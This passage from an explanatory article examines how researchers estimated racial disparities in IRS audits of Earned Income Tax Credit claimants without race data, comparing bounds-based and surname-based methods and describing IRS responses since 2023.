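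Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, which explains about a fifth of the gap by the researchers' main calculation. Unequal audit rates among claimants explain between 70% and 73%, though other reasonable ways of dividing the gap put this share between 32% and 83%. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but faced 43% of the audits of claimants, according to Stanford University's institute for AI research (Stanford HAI, 2023).

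The IRS conducts almost all of these audits by mail, and about two-thirds take place before it pays the refund. A family that doesn't answer usually loses the money.

### What the selection program looks for

Deliberate discrimination by staff is unlikely to explain the gap among EITC claimants, because a computer program with no information about race selects about three-quarters of their audited returns. Black claimants did underreport more tax on average, but Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS still audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

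To study what the program was designed to find, the researchers then simulated different rules for selecting returns to audit. They used nearly 72,000 randomly chosen returns whose errors were known from audits in which examiners had checked almost every line. Some rules used the true errors, as if the IRS knew them in advance, and others used predictions from information available before an audit. The table shows the resulting audit rates for EITC claimants, with the total number of audits held constant. The rates by race come from fractional counting.

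| Returns chosen for audit | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 2.99% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Choosing audits to find overclaimed credits produced a racial gap close to the real one, whereas choosing them to find underreported tax of any kind reversed the gap. The details of the IRS program are confidential, but according to public documents, it aims to find people who claim refundable credits they don't qualify for.

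The reversal happens because the two targets lead to audits of different kinds of misreporting. Large overclaims usually involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, and by the fractional estimate 27% of Black claimants made this error, compared with 16% of others. The rules may be partly responsible, because someone who lives with an unmarried partner and helps support the partner's child generally can't claim that child. The largest amounts of underreported tax come mostly from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

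The target explains only part of the gap. With perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap would have been about 1.1 percentage points instead of nearly 2. Some of the remainder may come from poor predictions. For example, the birth records the IRS uses to check claims more often lack the father's name for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to all underreporting would also cost more. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. In the simulations based on predictions, the change raised the annual cost from $13 million to $134 million and the underreported tax found from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion. The IRS would lose some of that money to appeals and unpaid debts, but the extra tax found is about 15 times the extra cost.

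### A range with no assumptions about audits and race

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that without conditions like those in the tax study, analysts generally can't narrow a gap between groups to one number, even with unlimited data.

Consider all the people with a particular surname in a particular area. The analyst knows how many are Black and how many the IRS audited, but not how many are both. A table of race against audits has four unknown cells, and the known totals provide only three independent equations. The number of audited Black people can be anything from the smallest to the largest value that fits:

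smallest = the greater of 0 and (audited + Black − everyone)

largest = the smaller of audited and Black

If the race probabilities are right, adding up these limits over all surnames and areas gives the narrowest range certain to contain the true gap. In the example with 2,000 filers, all 50 audited people could be Black, or none, so the gap could be anywhere from −5 to +5 percentage points.

Real audits are also rare, and Elzayn and colleagues report that this approach couldn't even show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. Their narrower range depends entirely on the two sign conditions, so the test against voter records is essential to their argument.

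The wider range is more useful when the available information almost determines race or the outcome. Kallus and colleagues found a narrow range in a study of medicine doses, where they inferred race from genetic data, but a very wide one for mortgages, where they relied on location and income. They call any single estimate made without further assumptions "fundamentally spurious". This is a fair warning about using fractional counting or regression alone, but a single estimate can still be justified when its assumptions are credible.

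### One number from surnames

In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) get a single estimate by assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share any other recorded characteristics in the analysis. Their method, BIRDiE, is the correction for BISG that Dasanaike compared with language models. Three of the researchers also worked on the tax audit study.

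Suppose that in one area 80% of people called Washington and 20% of people called Miller are Black, and the IRS audits 3.4% of the Washingtons and 1.6% of the Millers. If surname doesn't affect the chance of an audit within each racial group, the audit rates must be 4% for Black residents and 1% for everyone else. Each surname gives one equation, and a real area has many more surnames than racial groups, so there are usually more than enough equations to find each group's rate. Comparing people within the same area also keeps differences between rich and poor areas from distorting the result, as they did in the lending example.

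With real data, solving the equations directly can produce impossible answers, such as a negative audit rate. McCartan and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100% and uses data from other areas to help estimate each area's rates.

In a test on a million North Carolina voters, the share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. Fractional counting gave an estimate of 24.1 points for this gap, labelling each voter with the most likely race gave 32.5, and the new method gave 48.5.

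They also applied the method to 17 million tax returns from 2019 and estimated that 10.6% of white filers deducted mortgage interest from their taxable income, compared with 6.5% of Black, 4.6% of Hispanic and 12% of Asian filers. They had no records of the filers' race to check these estimates against.

BIRDiE, like a regression on surnames alone, fails when someone acts on the surname itself. A recruiter might do this, and so might a political campaign choosing which voters to contact. In the recruiter's case, fractional counting may work better, provided the race probabilities take into account everything the recruiter saw.

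It also fails if surnames reveal differences within a broad racial category, as they can among Asian Americans. To test for this, McCartan and colleagues sorted surnames into nine groups, mostly by origin, and let outcomes differ between the groups. Their estimates of party registration changed by only one percentage point on average. This is reassuring for North Carolina, where about 92% of the voters in their file were white or Black, but less so for a state with a large Asian population.

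Even if the IRS program doesn't read surnames, the assumption would fail for tax audits if Black taxpayers with distinctively Black surnames were poorer than their Black neighbours with other surnames. The voter records used in the audit study can't rule this out. In those records, audits became more common within each race as the probability of being Black rose, but that probability combined first name, surname and address. A range is therefore easier to defend here than a single number.

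### Why a range can be enough

The IRS can change what its audit selection program targets without knowing any taxpayer's race. It audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a large gap at either end of the range, and the alternative target found more underreported tax. The change is therefore probably worthwhile, even though it is uncertain how much it would reduce the gap.

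The range would be much less useful for compensation, as in the Ally case, where the size of the gap and each borrower's race both mattered. A range that included zero would also be a poor basis for changing the IRS program to reduce racial disparity, because the gap might run in the other direction and the change could widen it.

Besides reducing the gap, the IRS may want to discourage false claims or avoid burdening honest taxpayers, and the simulations didn't measure either effect. But Congress doesn't require the agency to put overclaimed credits ahead of other errors. The high audit rate for the EITC dates to a 1997 deal in which Republicans in Congress agreed to keep funding the credit in return for stricter enforcement.

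### What the IRS has done since

The researchers released an early version of the study in January 2023. That May, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee's chair, Ron Wyden, that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. In September the IRS (2023) said its own work with the Treasury had broadly confirmed them. It had already made some changes to how it selected EITC returns, and its tests suggested that the changes would reduce disparities and bring in more money for each dollar spent.

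The agency also planned to conduct far fewer mail audits of the EITC and three other credits starting in October 2023, according to Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants*. In May 2024, Time quoted Werfel as saying that the IRS had acted to "dramatically reduce" these audits and had changed how it selected them.

Fewer EITC audits would probably narrow the racial gap even without a better selection rule, because most of the gap came from those audits. Replacing them with audits of business income is harder, since business audits need more staff time and expertise. The IRS lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025 (Williamson and Chen, 2026, *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*). Its audits collected $3.5 billion less that fiscal year as thousands of auditors and other staff left (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*).

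The agency also has a reason to target refundable credits again. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the improper share of refundable credit payments rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. Mail audits are the cheapest way to pursue these payments.

Audits still fell mainly on the richest and poorest taxpayers in September 2026, according to *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026). This doesn't show whether the racial gap has narrowed, because in 2014 the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others at every income level. The estimates by Elzayn and colleagues end with tax year 2018, so someone with access to newer tax records would have to repeat the calculation to find out whether the changes worked.
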